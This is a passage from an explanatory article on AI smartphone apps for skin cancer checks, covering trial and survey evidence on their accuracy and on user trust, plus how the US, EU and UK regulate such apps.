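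The later randomised trial of SkinVision, which MDedge reported, deals with the problem that worried people are more likely to choose an app. The increase in visits for benign lesions was smaller, at 13 per 1,000 people, perhaps because the trial also counted people who were offered the app but didn't use it. The trial may not show whether the app saves lives. According to the Dutch trial register Onderzoek met Mensen, the comparison group also gets the app after a year, so any later difference in deaths would reflect only a one-year head start.

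Newer figures from the company can't replace following up all users. SkinVision's *Calculate your benefit* cites feedback from Dutch users in the first quarter of 2026, covering 86,955 low-risk checks and 13,196 high-risk ones. There were about 6 responses per 100 low-risk checks and 24 per 100 high-risk checks. The company therefore knows less about users with low-risk results, for whom a missed cancer is the main danger. Someone falsely reassured in March might also not learn of the mistake until long after the survey.

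### Would a low-risk result keep people at home?

*Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home* describes a pilot of an app in three Dutch family practices. Swain, Masic and colleagues (2026) report in *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust* that 54% of patients in that pilot with a benign lesion and a low-risk rating would have felt reassured enough to cancel their appointment. Nearly half would still have gone, which limits how much work such an app can save doctors.

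Swain and colleagues ran an experiment with 879 Dutch adults from a hospital's patient panel. Each person imagined checking a mole and saw four results: a high-risk and a low-risk one from AI alone, and the same two from AI supervised remotely by a dermatologist. Average trust was 66 out of 100 for AI alone and 77 with the dermatologist. Supervision also raised the odds that people intended to follow the advice by a factor of 1.7.

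Participants intended more strongly to follow the advice after a high-risk result than after a low-risk one, especially if the researchers had asked them to imagine being worried rather than curious. However, these were only intentions, and the mole was imaginary. Participants were 62 years old on average and a fifth had already had skin cancer, so younger app users might respond differently.

The researchers classed people as neglecting low-risk advice if they planned to see a family doctor within a week. That makes sense if the aim is to reduce unnecessary appointments and the app is accurate. But if the app often misses melanomas, the appointment is a sensible precaution, and users who follow the advice more closely are more likely to be harmed.

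Extra trust in supervised advice is warranted only if the dermatologist improves that advice. In the insurer study, dermatologists changed far more high-risk ratings than low-risk ones, so supervision may have done more to prevent false alarms than to catch missed cancers. If so, users have more reason to place extra trust in a high-risk result than in a low-risk one.

### What people say they want

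Most people in surveys want a clinician involved. The University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026) describes a study in which more than 2,300 patients, family doctors and members of the public in the UK chose between hypothetical AI tools. The tools differed in accuracy, cost, setting, and the range of skin tones used to develop and test them. Avoiding missed cancers mattered most to every group, especially family doctors. People preferred tools that professionals use in a doctor's surgery to ones that patients use alone at home.

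Earlier surveys had similar results. In *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, researchers asked 55 people at high risk of melanoma and 59 melanoma patients how they would like their skin checked. The favourite choice was a dermatologist with 3D total-body photography. Neither group preferred an app alone, and only three people chose an app combined with a dermatologist. Still, nearly all participants thought AI could improve a doctor's diagnosis.

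People's behavior is partly consistent with wanting a human opinion. Fewer than 1% of the 2.2 million Dutch adults completed a check with the free app, though many may have had no worrying mole. Some of those who used it saw a doctor even after a reassuring result.

But Practical Dermatology's *Analysis of Dermatology Mobile Apps with AI Capability Reveals Weaknesses, Transparency Concerns* reports that people widely download AI dermatology apps despite limited evidence that they work. A search of the app stores in late 2023 found 41 relevant apps. People may still care about missed cancers as much as they claim. Participants in the Bristol study were told how accurate each imaginary tool was, while someone browsing an app store may have no reliable figures to compare.

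### What approval and an app store listing prove

In the US, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose disease, even if the user is a patient. The FDA can require evidence before such software goes on sale. Physics World reported in 2020 that no skin cancer assessment app had US approval. The FDA has since authorised DermaSensor, but only for use by doctors.

An app can reach US users without FDA authorisation, and regulators may intervene only afterwards. In 2015, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted against sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective for claiming without adequate evidence that the apps could detect melanoma.

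In the EU, a medical app needs a CE mark, which declares that it meets the legal requirements. Under the rules in force in 2020, skin cancer apps were in class I, the lowest-risk class, alongside plasters and reading glasses. Makers of class I products can usually apply the mark themselves. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. Transitional rules allow some older products to stay on sale until the end of 2028.

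Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the older EU rules, so a manufacturer may still be able to put a diagnostic app in the lowest risk class. Britain also accepts many devices with a CE mark, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. NICE's conditional approval of DERM covers a particular use in the NHS and is not evidence about apps that patients download themselves.

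An app with a valid CE mark can still flag too many harmless lesions, as the one in the 2022 study of melanoma patients did. An app store listing is even weaker evidence, because Apple and Google don't require a clinical trial to approve an app, and the app that missed all 20 melanomas was listed in a store.

AJMC (2024) quotes researchers who want developers to disclose, at a minimum, their algorithms, their training and test data, how much clinicians were involved, any supporting publications, and what happens to users' photographs. With that information, users could at least check whether anyone had tested the app on melanomas and on skin like their own.
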